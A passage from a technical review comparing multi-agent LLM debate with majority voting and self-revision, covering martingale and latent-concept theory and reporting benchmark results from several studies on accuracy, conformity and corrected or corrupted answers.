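3. For every answer it sees, it adds one to the number of the option chosen. It then answers again.

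Suppose five identical agents answer a question with two options. Each starts with a weight of 3 on the right option and 2 on the wrong one, so it answers correctly with probability 0.6. Each agent then sees all five answers and adds 1 to an option's weight for every answer that chose it. If four answers are right, the weights become 7 and 3, and the probability of answering correctly rises to 0.7. If only one is right, the weights become 4 and 6, and the probability falls to 0.4. The probability rises in 34% of cases, falls in 32% and stays the same in the rest, and its average remains exactly 0.6.

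The general argument is short. Let p be the probability of the right option and S the agent's total. An agent that sees n answers, each right with probability p, adds np to the right option on average and n to its total. Its expected new probability is

(pS + np)/(S + n) = p.

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value, such as a gambler's wealth in a fair game. If accuracy in a debate is a martingale, individual debates can go well or badly, but changes towards the right answer and changes away from it balance on average.

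The theorem requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it sees, itself included. Identical agents that all see one another meet this condition, but agents in a ring generally don't, because after one round of random answers they have seen different answers. Each agent also has a total, which measures how firmly it holds its belief. An agent with a total of 100 hardly moves when it sees five more answers. For agents with different beliefs, Choi and colleagues show that the panel's pooled belief is still a martingale if everyone sees everyone and all the totals are equal. The average agent can therefore improve if the more accurate agents hold their beliefs more firmly, which is the idea behind weighting answers by confidence.

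The martingale describes the average agent, but the group's answer comes from a vote. In the example, a vote on the first answers is right 68.3% of the time. After one exchange, the average agent is still right 60% of the time, but a vote on the new answers is right only 66.7% of the time. All five agents have now heard the same first answers, which may happen to be mostly right or mostly wrong, so their errors are no longer independent. In this model, debating before the vote slightly reduces the group's accuracy.

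Choi and colleagues also prove a version of Condorcet's theorem for questions with several options, but it applies only to panels of more than K/Δ² agents, where K is the number of options and Δ is the right option's lead over the next. With four options and a lead of ten percentage points, that means more than 400 agents. For small panels, the claim that voting accounts for nearly all of the improvement in accuracy depends on experiments.

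The main limitation of the model is that agents count answers and ignore reasons. An agent could use the count better than this updating rule does. If it knew that its peers were each independently right 60% of the time, a 4–1 split would justify 77% confidence in the majority's option, starting from even odds. But its best choice would always be the majority's option, so it would be right 68.3% of the time, exactly as often as the vote. To beat the vote, agents need information that the count doesn't contain, such as a reason they can check or a sign of which peer is more reliable.

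### How voting and debate compared

Choi and colleagues tested groups of five agents on seven benchmarks, including arithmetic, medical exam questions, formal logic and common sense. The table gives average accuracy for two small models when every agent saw all the others' answers.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Majority vote, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
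| Debate, 2 rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, 3 rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Debate, 5 rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Qwen's average depends heavily on one benchmark. In arithmetic, the vote scored 99% and two rounds of debate scored 76%. On the other six benchmarks together, the vote averaged 73.2% and debate 73.4%. With Llama, the vote scored higher than debate on five of the seven benchmarks. With three GPT-4 agents, tested on four of the benchmarks, debate was never more than 1.6 points away from the vote. Debate did somewhat better when Choi and colleagues gave Qwen agents different roles, such as doctor and psychologist. On the medical questions, it scored 84.2% after two rounds, compared with 82.4% for the vote.

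As evidence for the martingale, Choi and colleagues show that the average agent's accuracy stays nearly flat from round to round. Qwen's accuracy on the medical questions was 80.2% after both the first and the fifth round, but on formal logic it fell from 49.4% to 40.5%. The curves also appear to begin only after the first exchange. A lone Qwen agent got 81.4% of the arithmetic problems right, while the five debaters averaged 54.0% at the first point on the curve. A martingale would not produce such a drop, so the exchange itself seems to have made the answers worse on this task.

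Unreadable answers can distort the comparison between debate and voting enough to reverse the result. In a further test on GSM8K, Choi and colleagues first extracted the agents' answers with the rules that Du and colleagues had used, and debate scored 75.3% while the vote scored 67.0%. When they then told the agents to state their final answers in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and the vote scored 94.0%.

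The paper also tested three versions of debate designed to favour correct answers. In the first, an agent that gave the right answer kept it for the rest of the debate. This raised Qwen's average accuracy after five rounds from about 71% to 82.9%, but it requires the answer key. The other two versions are practical because they use the majority's answer in place of the answer key. Agents that agreed with the majority kept their answers in one version, which scored 75.2%, and agents adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time in the other, which scored 75.8%. Both did better than ordinary debate but worse than majority voting.

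### When a correct answer can win the panel over

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, present a theorem that debate beats an initial majority vote. In their model, agents use the whole of each other's responses to infer a latent concept, an unstated understanding of the question that guides the answer. In the weight example, the true concept would include the fact that the question asks for kilograms. An agent that sees question x and responses z₁ to zₙ updates its belief in a concept θ by the rule

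P(θ | x, z₁, …, zₙ) ∝ P(θ) · P(x | θ) · P(z₁ | θ) · … · P(zₙ | θ).

A response that would be likely under the true concept and unlikely under the others raises every reader's belief in the true concept. Hu and colleagues make five assumptions:

- The true concept leads to correct answers more often than any other.
- The question itself fits the true concept better than any other.
- No agent rules out any concept from the start.
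- Given the concept, the agents' responses are independent.
- At least one initial response fits the true concept better than any other, which gives the debate a correct seed.

From these they derive two theorems. The first is that expected accuracy in the next round is higher when the current responses include a correct seed than when they include none. The second, which relies on the first, is that the debate's final answer is right more often than a vote on the initial responses.

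The proof of the first theorem establishes only that adding a correct seed to a given set of responses improves the odds on the truth, which is less than the theorem claims. Suppose the correct seed fits the true concept three times as well as a wrong one, while four other responses fit the wrong concept three times as well as the true one. Multiplying the five ratios gives 3 × (1/3)⁴, so the odds on the true concept fall to 1/27 of their earlier value, whereas five uninformative responses would have left them unchanged. To outweigh the other four, the correct response would have to fit the true concept more than 81 times as well as the wrong one. A calculation that anyone can check might meet that threshold, but a bare assertion wouldn't.

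Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, argue that the two theories are compatible. Choi's theorem describes a neutral regime in which identical agents exchange answers symmetrically, and Hu's describes a corrective regime in which a correct initial answer, or seed, improves later answers. But a correct seed isn't enough to produce that improvement. In the example for Choi's model, at least one of the five agents starts with the right answer 99% of the time, yet the average agent gains nothing. Choi's agents give every answer the same weight, while Hu's can give more weight to a response that makes better sense of the question. Debate improves accuracy on average if right answers are more persuasive than wrong ones.

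Yoa and colleagues also put a lower bound on the gain from consulting others selectively. In their design, a leading agent answers alone and consults its peers only if the probabilities of its own words suggest that it is unsure. The gain in accuracy is at least

P(leader unsure) · ρ · δ,

where ρ is the chance that the consulted peers include a correct seed and δ is the improvement that a seed brings. If the leader is unsure on 30% of questions, ρ is 0.5 and δ is 0.2, the gain is three percentage points. The bound compares the design with the leader alone, not with a vote. It also assumes that consulting peers who are all wrong does no harm, which is the very risk that conformity creates.

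Hu and colleagues tested their own procedure with seven agents running on one model and up to ten rounds of debate. In most tasks, the agents judged other answers, for example by choosing the better of two. The table shows debate's accuracy minus majority vote's, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemini-2.0-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench | +0.3 | −4.4 | −7.8 | +0.8 |
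| JudgeBench | +2.1 | +0.2 | −1.9 | +1.9 |
| LLMBar | +1.0 | +3.6 | +2.3 | +4.1 |
| TruthfulQA | +1.5 | −3.9 | +1.4 | +2.3 |
| MLLM-Judge (with images) | +1.1 | −0.5 | not tested | +1.3 |
| JudgeAnything (with images) | 0.0 | −0.8 | not tested | +2.3 |

Debate scored higher in 15 of the 22 comparisons and lower in six, but its average gain was only 0.3 points. Most of the gains are smaller than the standard errors of the two scores, and debate used many more responses than the vote. Results were better for Gemini, the strongest model, which improved with debate on all six benchmarks, by 2.1 points on average. Stronger models may be better at recognising a correct argument, although results from one model aren't enough to show this. Hu and colleagues attribute the poor results on BIG-Bench to easy questions on which the agents already agreed. That would explain a gain close to zero, but not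 a loss of 7.8 points.

On JudgeBench, most panels were unanimous by the second round, with either all seven agents correct or none. Choi's counting rule doesn't produce such extreme agreement. Each new set of answers has less effect as the totals grow, so the agents continue to disagree.

Hu and colleagues also added a rule for stopping the debate once the results are stable. After each round, they count how many agents answer each question correctly and fit a mixture of two Beta-Binomial distributions to these counts. The mixture can have one peak for questions the panel mostly gets right and another for those it mostly gets wrong. They then compare the fitted distribution with the previous round's using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The debate ends when this gap stays below 0.05 for two rounds in a row.

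The rule ended debates after two to eight rounds, and accuracy was never more than 1.03 points lower than after the full ten. But the rule uses the number of correct agents, so it can only be applied to questions with known answers. A designer could use it to choose a number of rounds in advance, and could use Morandi's sequential test to decide when to end a debate on a new question.

### The pull of the majority

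Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, use the same kind of latent-concept model to show how debate fails. Each response multiplies the odds between two concepts, so similar responses have a cumulative effect. Suppose the question itself favours the true concept by 20 to 1, but each response from the majority fits a wrong concept twice as well as the true one. After four such responses, the true concept is still slightly more likely, because the odds have shifted by a factor of 16. A fifth raises the factor to 32, which makes the wrong concept more likely. Estornell and Liu prove that as the number of similar responses grows, the next answer comes to depend only on their shared concept, and not on the question or the other responses.

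This reasoning is sound when responses are independent evidence, but those from copies of one model are not. The formula above multiplies the odds by 512 for nine responses. If nine agents are worth only about two independent voters, as Kohli found for one panel, the factor should be between 4 and 5.

A second theorem shows that as a panel of identical agents grows, the probability that another round of debate changes the most likely concept falls to zero. This is because a large sample of responses already reflects the model's existing tendencies.

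Estornell and Liu then define a misconception as a wrong concept that, to an agent, fits more than half of a certain kind of question better than the true concept does. They prove that the panel's expected accuracy after debate falls as more of its agents share the same misconception. Hu's second assumption rules out shared misconceptions, because it requires the true concept to fit every question best for every agent. Much of the disagreement between the two theories is therefore about whether models share misconceptions, and the correlated errors of real models suggest that they often do.

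To test whether models follow the majority, Estornell and Liu showed them 11 responses to a question. They chose a target answer at random and varied how many of the responses supported it, with the rest supporting a different answer. The more responses gave the target answer, the more likely the models were to repeat it. Because the target was random, its correctness can't fully explain this effect. However, the responses were texts rather than just votes, so the models may have been influenced by the arguments as well as by the number of responses on each side.

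Estornell and Liu ran ordinary debates among six agents on four benchmarks, using panels of one model and panels split evenly between two. In all 12 comparisons, the mixed panel did no better than a panel made up only of its better model. On arithmetic, for example, six GPT-3.5 agents scored 88%, six Llama-3 agents scored 33%, and three of each scored 76%. Agents in a mixed panel may share fewer misconceptions, but the panel may also have to include weaker agents.

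### Opinions inside and outside the group's range

Researchers who study how opinions spread among people have their own models of revision. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, compare two of them with the behaviour of language models. In the DeGroot model, each agent moves part of the way towards its neighbours at every round:

xᵢ(k + 1) = xᵢ(k) + ε · Σ (xⱼ(k) − xᵢ(k)).

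Here xᵢ(k) is agent i's opinion after round k, the sum covers its neighbours j, and ε sets the step size. If all five agents in the running example influence one another equally, every upward pull on one is matched by a downward pull on another, so their mean stays at 52 while their answers converge on it. In outlier revision, only one agent moves, so the mean shifts towards the other four.

The Friedkin–Johnsen model adds stubbornness. Each agent makes the DeGroot move but is also pulled back towards its initial opinion:

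xᵢ(k + 1) = λ · (DeGroot move) + (1 − λ) · xᵢ(0).

An agent with λ equal to 1 has no stubbornness, and one with λ equal to 0 never changes its answer. Suppose the outlier at 88 has a λ of one half, so it answers each prompt with the midpoint between 88 and the current mean, while the other four agents keep their answers. Its answers are 70, 68.2, 68.02 and so on, approaching 68, while the mean approaches 48. The outlier stays more than 20 above the mean, so a program with a threshold of 20 would keep prompting it until the round limit.

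In both models, with small enough steps, every new opinion is a weighted average of earlier ones, so no agent can move outside the range of the initial opinions. For example, a panel that starts between 40 and 88 can't reach a true value of 95. Agents that exchange reasons can leave that range. In the gem puzzle, two agents that had each undercounted a different kind of gem could combine their correct counts and reach a higher total than either first answer.

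Pokharel and Dantu used a medical task to test whether agents' probabilities would move outside the range of their initial values. Three agents running the same model read a list of symptoms and gave probabilities for their five most likely diseases. Each agent then revised its answer five times, each time seeing one neighbour's most recent answer. Each model had 30 runs across ten cases. A run counted as an escape if any agent's probability for the correct disease rose more than 0.10 above the highest initial probability for that disease.

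| Model | Runs with an escape | Average rise above the initial range | Runs ending on the correct disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 77% | 0.22 | 43% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23% | 0.08 | 57% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27% | 0.07 | 57% |

To explain the escapes, Pokharel and Dantu propose that each agent has a hidden anchor, a belief that influences its answers in every round and may differ from its first answer. They estimated the anchors from some runs and used them to predict how answers changed in others. For Llama, the anchors explained 44% of the variation in these changes, against about 5% for either classical model. The anchors did no better than the classical models for Qwen and much worse for gpt-oss, so the evidence for them is limited to one model and one task.

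With an escape threshold of 0.02 instead of 0.10, all three models escaped in about 75% of runs. Chance alone could produce that figure, because the test compares the highest of 15 later probabilities with the highest of three initial ones. If all 18 were random draws from the same distribution, the highest would come from the later rounds 83% of the time. Llama's larger movements are harder to attribute to chance, but showing that the neighbour's answer contributed to them would require a self-revision baseline. The model that moved furthest was also the least accurate.

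## Does deliberation beat voting on questions with a known answer?

In theory, debate beats a vote only when agents switch from wrong answers to right ones more often than the reverse. Tests of whether this happens in mathematics, general knowledge and medicine have given mixed results, partly because they compare debate with different baselines. Debate often beats a vote on the agents' first answers, but it does less well against agents that reconsider their answers alone.

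### Ten copies, with and without an exchange

*The Cost of Consensus* isolates what the other agents contribute. Each panel consisted of ten copies of one small model (Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-3-8B or Llama-3.1-8B) and answered questions from two hard test sets. GSM-Hard contains grade-school mathematics problems with the numbers replaced by larger, unusual ones. MMLU-Hard is a selection of MMLU questions on college physics and mathematics, formal logic, econometrics and accounting. Qwen answered 1,017 GSM-Hard problems, and every other pairing of model and test used 100 questions. Each experiment ran three times.

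Every panel gave ten independent answers in round one and revised them in rounds two and three, under one of three conditions:

- In debate, each agent saw its own last answer along with the answers, stated confidence and shortened reasoning of the other nine.
- In self-revision, each agent saw only its own last answer.
- In the irrelevant-reasons control, each agent saw reasoning that other agents had written about different problems.

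In all three conditions, the panel's answer was the most common final answer among its agents, so self-revision also ended in a vote, but the ten agents never communicated. The table gives accuracy and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that a panel processed and generated per question, a common measure of how much computation is used.

| Questions and model | One agent, one answer | Debate | Irrelevant reasons | Self-revision | Tokens, debate | Tokens, self-revision |
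|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% | 18,240 | 5,396 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% | 23,816 | 10,707 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% | 17,809 | 5,335 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% | 17,401 | 6,170 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 28,631 | 12,831 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% | 18,723 | 7,009 |

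Self-revision scored higher than debate in every row and used 30% to 45% as many tokens, although the two Llama differences could be due to chance. Most of the extra tokens in debate come from agents reading what the others wrote. Letting each Qwen agent see two peers instead of nine cut debate's token use by more than half and left accuracy about the same, still below that of self-revision.

On GSM-Hard, debate more than doubled Qwen's accuracy over a single answer, but agents that never saw a peer's answer improved just as much, so the gain came from trying again. One likely reason is that the first prompt asked for at most four lines of working and the revision prompt did not. Debate also beat any possible vote on the first answers, because at least one of the ten agents was right at the start on only 39.7% of the problems. Comparing debate only with a single answer or a vote would therefore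 have overstated its benefit.

Reasons taken from unrelated problems helped Qwen 4.4 points more than relevant ones did. The unrelated reasons may contain useful arithmetic or examples of good formatting, but the relevant ones do too, so that alone doesn't explain the difference.

The MMLU-Hard result for Qwen is less secure, because self-revision's six-point lead over debate disappeared at a higher temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Self-revision fell from 66.7% to 60.0%, while debate scored 61.7%. The difference between the two methods at the higher temperature isn't statistically significant.

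A single agent told to reason carefully and check its work sometimes matched a group. On MMLU-Hard, one Qwen agent with these instructions scored 66.7% using 619 tokens, the same score as ten self-revising agents using 6,170. On GSM-Hard, it scored only 43.5%, well below debate.

### Three routes to failure

*The Cost of Consensus* gives "sycophantic conformity" and two other explanations for debate's poor results. In "contextual fragility", the added text disrupts reasoning that was correct. In "consensus collapse", some agents have the right answer but a different answer wins the vote. The table gives the last-round rates for all three and for corrections.

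| Questions and model | Agents matching the previous majority | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Right answer present but outvoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen | 73.4% | 6.9% | 18.8% | 5.7% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral | 26.5% | 70.0% | 10.7% | 32.3% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama | 58.4% | 10.9% | 8.0% | 9.3% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen | 85.5% | 12.9% | 18.9% | 13.7% |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral | 80.5% | 14.8% | 17.7% | 19.0% |
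| MMLU-Hard, Llama | 70.2% | 21.4% | 15.8% | 24.3% |

The conformity rates appear to count every agent whose answer matches the previous round's majority, including agents that held that answer from the beginning, so they can overstate how often agents switched to the majority answer. On MMLU-Hard, 87.2% of Qwen agents gave their panel's most common answer in round one, before they had seen any other agent's answer. The 85.5% conformity rate two rounds later is therefore weak evidence of switching. Better evidence is that agreement rose to 90.1% with debate and fell to 81.7% with self-revision.

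Contextual fragility is clearest in Ministral's results on GSM-Hard. Over the three rounds, the panel's accuracy fell from 27.7% to 18.3%, then rose to 20.7%. In the last round, agents with a right answer abandoned it 70% of the time. Conformity can't be the main cause, because the agents agreed less after debate than after self-revision. Irrelevant reasons also did damage, which suggests that the extra text was part of the problem. Of the 300 problems attempted, self-revision solved 100 that debate got wrong, and in 56 of those a majority of the debating agents had started with the right answer.

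Ministral's results on MMLU-Hard show that a technical limit can be mistaken for a failure of reasoning. In an earlier run, agents could write at most 350 tokens per turn. By the last round of debate, 82.2% of their answers were unreadable because the agents had run out of tokens, and debate trailed self-revision by 26.3 points. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens reduced the gap to 3.3 points. The 350-token limit also applied to GSM-Hard, but almost all of those answers were readable.

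Panels often outvote agents who have the right answer even without debate. In five of the six settings, the gap between how often at least one agent was right and how often the panel was right was wider after self-revision than after debate. For Llama on MMLU-Hard, the gap was 41.7 points after self-revision and 24.3 after debate. Debate narrowed the gap by removing right answers from the panel. At least one agent was right on 89.3% of the questions after self-revision, but on only 69.3% after debate. Some of those lost answers were probably lucky guesses, since at least one of ten agents choosing randomly among four options would be right 94% of the time.

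### Panels of mixed ability

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn and colleagues tested panels of different models and found that accuracy could fall over rounds of deliberation, even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones. Models switched from right answers to wrong ones under their peers' influence.

*The Cost of Consensus* also tested mixed panels, with five agents from each of two models.

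| Panel and questions | Mixed panel, debate | Mixed panel, self-revision | Better of the two models alone, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen and Llama, GSM-Hard | 33.7% | 35.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen and Llama, MMLU-Hard | 48.3% | 51.7% | 60.7% |
| Llama and Ministral, GSM-Hard | 62.0% | 50.0% | 39.3% |
| Llama and Ministral, MMLU-Hard | 48.0% | 54.5% | 62.0% |

The Qwen and Llama panels did almost as badly when their agents revised alone as when they debated, so most of the loss came with the change of members.

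Llama and Ministral are an exception on GSM-Hard. Debate between them beat self-revision by 12 points and was far more accurate than either model's debates with its own copies. The two models could have different weaknesses and so correct each other's mistakes. But the mixed panels answered only 100 questions per test in a single run, and the same pair did poorly on MMLU-Hard.

### Corrections and corruptions in 6,925 debates

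A much larger test favours debate. In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) tested 14 models from seven families, each in a panel of three copies. The agents answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, independently and then discussed them for three rounds. Corrections and corruptions here are changes in the panel's majority answer between the start and end of the discussion, not changes in individual agents' answers.

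Keeping the first vote in every debate would have prevented 251 of the 253 corruptions but lost 804 corrections. Debate therefore left the panels right on 553 more questions than the first vote did, a gain of about eight percentage points.

However, that vote was a weak baseline. It used three answers, while a full debate produced twelve. Three agents can also give three different answers, and Li and colleagues broke such ties alphabetically. They needed this rule for about 10% of the majorities in the debates they released. When discussion turns a three-way split into agreement on the right answer, the result counts in favor of debate, although a few more independent answers might also have broken the tie.

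The risk of corruption varied enormously between models. The table shows how often debate overturned a majority that had started out right.

| Model family | Right majorities lost |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek (1 model) | 0.0% |
| Google (2) | 0.3% |
| OpenAI (2) | 1.5% |
| Anthropic (1) | 2.2% |
| Meta (1) | 8.5% |
| Phi (1) | 10.2% |
| Qwen (6) | 25.1% on average, from 5.1% to 47.6% |

How often agents change their answers doesn't explain these differences. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B revised at almost the same rate, but Llama lost correct majorities four times as often. Accuracy can also stay nearly the same while answers change in both directions. In a separate run on 200 questions, a panel of GLM-4.6 agents went from 76.0% to 75.5% because six answers changed from right to wrong and five from wrong to right.

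Li and colleagues then tested eleven set-ups with reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The agents either debated or revised privately, starting from the same first answers, and debate produced more right answers. This is the opposite of the main result in *The Cost of Consensus*. That paper's small trial of a reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, had mixed results. On MMLU-Hard, debate scored 90%, compared with 86% for a vote on the first answers and 87% for self-revision. On GSM-Hard, the vote and self-revision both scored slightly higher than debate. Each set had 100 questions, so debate's gain over the vote on MMLU-Hard was four questions.

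Newer models may be less likely to change their answers. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) tested committees of two or three agents, some of them running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. In 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons, a member's first and last answers were the same. The 50 questions asked for opinions on political and social issues and had no right answers, so the study could not count corrections or corruptions. Agents might change their answers more often when another agent can point out a mistake. If they change them just as rarely on factual questions, debate can't raise or lower their accuracy much.

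### When someone starts with the right answer

*When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with a stronger baseline, a vote among 20 independent answers. Four copies of a small model, either Qwen3-4B or OLMo-3-7B, debated questions from competition mathematics (AMC12 and MATH500), graduate-level science (GPQA) and five subjects in MMLU-Redux, a revised version of MMLU. The debates ran for five rounds, but the comparison used the majority answer after the third, when the four copies had produced 16 answers. The two methods therefore used roughly the same number of answers, though the debating copies also had to read one another's.

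With Qwen, debate averaged 74.8% and the vote 71.6%. With OLMo, debate averaged 60.1% and the vote 58.2%. These averages count 60 questions on a moral subject as much as 739 competition problems. On those 60 questions, Qwen scored 30% with the vote and 50% with debate, which accounts for 2.5 points of its 3.2-point average gain. Plain debate averaged 67.7% on the same questions in five later runs, so a single run is not a reliable measure of performance on them. If every question counts equally, debate's gain is 2.0 points for Qwen and 0.5 for OLMo. With both models, debate beat the vote by more than three points on GPQA but scored lower than the vote on MATH500.

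Zhao and colleagues explain these differences by what the first answers contain. A vote can miss a right answer that only a minority holds, and debate may recover it. Debate may also find a right answer that nobody gave at first, or lose one that the vote had chosen:

gain over the first vote = outvoted right answers recovered + new right answers found − right votes lost.

With Qwen, over five test sets, the first vote was right on 75.7% of the questions, and at least one agent was right on 83.0%. Debate recovered 53% of the right answers that had been outvoted, and found the right answer to 10% of the questions that every agent had initially got wrong. But it lost the right answer on 5% of the questions that the vote had got right. Per 1,000 questions, that is about 40 recoveries, 17 new right answers and 38 losses, for a net gain of about 1.9 percentage points, close to the measured 2.3.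 The losses cancel most of the gains, even at a rate of 5%, because the vote was right on about ten times as many questions as those where a right answer was outvoted.

Across 20 combinations of test set and panel type with Qwen, debate gained more where more right answers had been outvoted (a correlation of 0.77). Part of this correlation is automatic, because both quantities are measured from the accuracy of the first vote, and an unlucky first vote raises both. Having a right answer on the panel also doesn't guarantee that debate will help. With OLMo on MATH500, the right answer was outvoted on 3% to 6% of questions for all four panel types, but each type ended less accurate than its first vote.

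Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues comes close to testing whether right answers are more persuasive. From debates that began with both right and wrong answers, they took one right and one wrong line of reasoning, removed the stated answers and matched the lengths. They measured how each changed the odds the model assigned to the right answer. If an agent followed whatever it read, the right reasoning would help about as much as the wrong reasoning hurt. The right reasoning helped more in all four combinations of model and test set, which is the advantage debate needs. However, the agents answered about two-thirds of these questions wrongly without any evidence from peers, so the wrong reasoning often had little room to lower the odds further.

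The study has no self-revision baseline. Some of the improvement from round to round may come from the agents' second attempts, as it did for Qwen on GSM-Hard.

### The medical council

Shaikh, Jeelani-Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative intelligence in AI*, gave 325 questions from the US medical licensing examination to a council of five GPT-4 agents. If the agents disagreed, a GPT-4 facilitator summarised each position, wrote a question about the point in dispute and asked them all to answer again, repeating this until they agreed. Only about a fifth of the questions needed discussion. Those that then reached a correct consensus took an average of 2.4 to 4.1 rounds, depending on the stage of the examination.

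The council was right on 94.7% of the questions, and a majority vote on the agents' first answers was right on 91.7%. The table covers the 65 questions on which the agents disagreed at first.

| | Council right | Council wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First vote right | 44 | 2 |
| First vote wrong | 10 | 9 |

Ten corrections against two corruptions is a good result and narrowly statistically significant, but the published figures are slightly inconsistent. The text mentions only one corruption, and the counts in the table imply that the vote got 92.3% of all questions right. The council's advantage is therefore eight to ten questions out of 325.

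Shaikh and colleagues also stress that the council never reached a right answer unless at least one agent had started with it, but this finding rests on only three discussions. All five agents began wrong on ten questions, and on seven of them they gave the same wrong answer, so they did not discuss those questions. The other three are too few to rule out the occasional new right answer that Zhao and colleagues observed.

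The council's discussion could end only when all five agents agreed, so disagreement fell to zero whether the final answer was right or wrong. This made unanimity a weaker sign of accuracy. The agents were right 97% of the time when they all agreed from the start, but 83% of the time when they agreed only after discussion. The disputed questions were probably harder, but someone who saw only the final unanimous answer couldn't tell whether the agents had agreed from the start.

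### Why the results differ

The choice of baseline accounts for much of the conflict. The table shows debate's lead in percentage points, which is negative where debate trailed.

| Panel and questions | Against a vote on the first answers | Against a vote among 20 answers | Against self-revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard (*The Cost of Consensus*) | at least 19.1 | not tested | −2.2 |
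| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard (same) | −7.0 | not tested | −27.6 |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning, GSM-Hard (same) | −1.0 | not tested | −1.6 |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning, MMLU-Hard (same) | 4.0 | not tested | 3.0 |
| 14 models, MMLU-Pro (Li and colleagues) | about 8 | not tested | ahead, in separate tests of reasoning models |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed subjects (Zhao and colleagues) | 2.3 | 3.2 | not tested |
| GPT-4, medical examination (Shaikh and colleagues) | 2.5 to 3.1 | not tested | not tested |

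None of these studies made all three comparisons, so none shows that debate beats both a larger vote and a private second attempt. Even a vote on the first answers, which uses the least computation, sometimes beats debate. Choi and colleagues found this with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

Model strength seems to matter too. In the tests by Li and colleagues, model families with more accurate first votes generally lost fewer correct majorities. Zhao and colleagues saw no gain from debate with Qwen2.5-3B but a steady one with the newer Qwen3-4B. However, they averaged the older model's results over four test sets and the newer model's over only two, which were the ones where debate helped most. Greater size alone does not ensure that debate helps. When *The Cost of Consensus* repeated the GSM-Hard test with Qwen2.5-32B, a model more than four times as large, debate scored 58.6% and self-revision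 63.0%. Training a model to reason at length may help more than making it larger, although the Qwen3-8B results are mixed.

Debate can help most when the agents disagree and some of them are right. It has little to offer when questions are so easy that nearly all the agents are right, or so hard that they share the same mistake. On MATH500, the first vote of four Qwen3-4B agents was right on 91.3% of the questions and at least one agent was right on 93.3%, so there was almost nothing to recover, and debate did not improve accuracy. On GPQA, the corresponding figures were 47.1% and 67.6%, and debate raised accuracy to 51.7%.

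Diversity helps if it doesn't bring in weaker agents. Zhao and colleagues made variants of a model by adding small random changes to its parameters, then chose four that together covered more of a set of practice questions. Over five runs, these panels beat plain debate by one to two points on average. The mixed panel of Qwen and Llama was more diverse, but it lost far more accuracy than discussion could recover.

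Most of this evidence comes from small or outdated models. The main results in *The Cost of Consensus* come from models with seven or eight billion parameters, those of Zhao and colleagues come from models with four and seven billion, and the medical council ran on a March 2023 version of GPT-4. Li and colleagues included stronger models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5. Morandi's panel, which included Claude Opus 4.6, was the closest to the 2026 frontier. Debate did no better than a vote in that test, but the vote was already right so often that debate had little to correct.

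## How much of the convergence is conformity?

Agents that start with different answers often end with the same one, but the answers alone don't show why. Suppose the agent that estimated 88 revises to 40 after seeing four answers in the forties. It may have deferred to the majority, or it may have noticed its unit mistake, either from a peer's reasons or on a second reading. Its answers may also be so unstable that it would have given a different number if asked again, regardless of what the prompt contained.

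Only the first of these is conformity, but you can't distinguish them by comparing answers before and after discussion. To separate them, an experimenter has to ask the same agent the same question several times and vary only what it sees of its peers.

### Three second attempts from one first answer

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, gave panels of five GPT-4o agents 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro. The agents disagreed on about a fifth of the questions, and 1,040 of these had complete records, giving 5,200 agent-question pairs. For each pair, the agent answered again in three separate calls, all starting from its first answer. It saw nothing from its peers in one call, their answers in another, and their answers and reasons in the third.

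If an agent changes its answer when asked again without seeing its peers' responses, Hao and colleagues count the change as instability. If it keeps its answer in that call but switches to a peer's answer when shown only the peers' answers, they call the switch "strict conformity". If it keeps its answer in both calls and adopts a peer's answer only after reading the peers' reasons, they attribute the change to the reasons.

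| What the agent did | Cases | Share | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed without seeing peers | 1,923 | 37.0% | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Switched on seeing peers' answers | 960 | 18.5% | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Switched only on seeing reasons | 487 | 9.4% | 166 | 146 | 175 |
| Changed in some other way | 143 | 2.8% | not reported | not reported | not reported |
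| Never changed | 1,687 | 32.4% | – | – | – |

Of the agents that changed their answer in at least one call, 55% did so without seeing a peer, and 27% meet the definition of strict conformity. Conformity led to slightly more corrections (349) than corruptions (295). Reasons ought to be a better ground for changing an answer, but they led to slightly more corruptions than corrections, although that difference could easily be chance.

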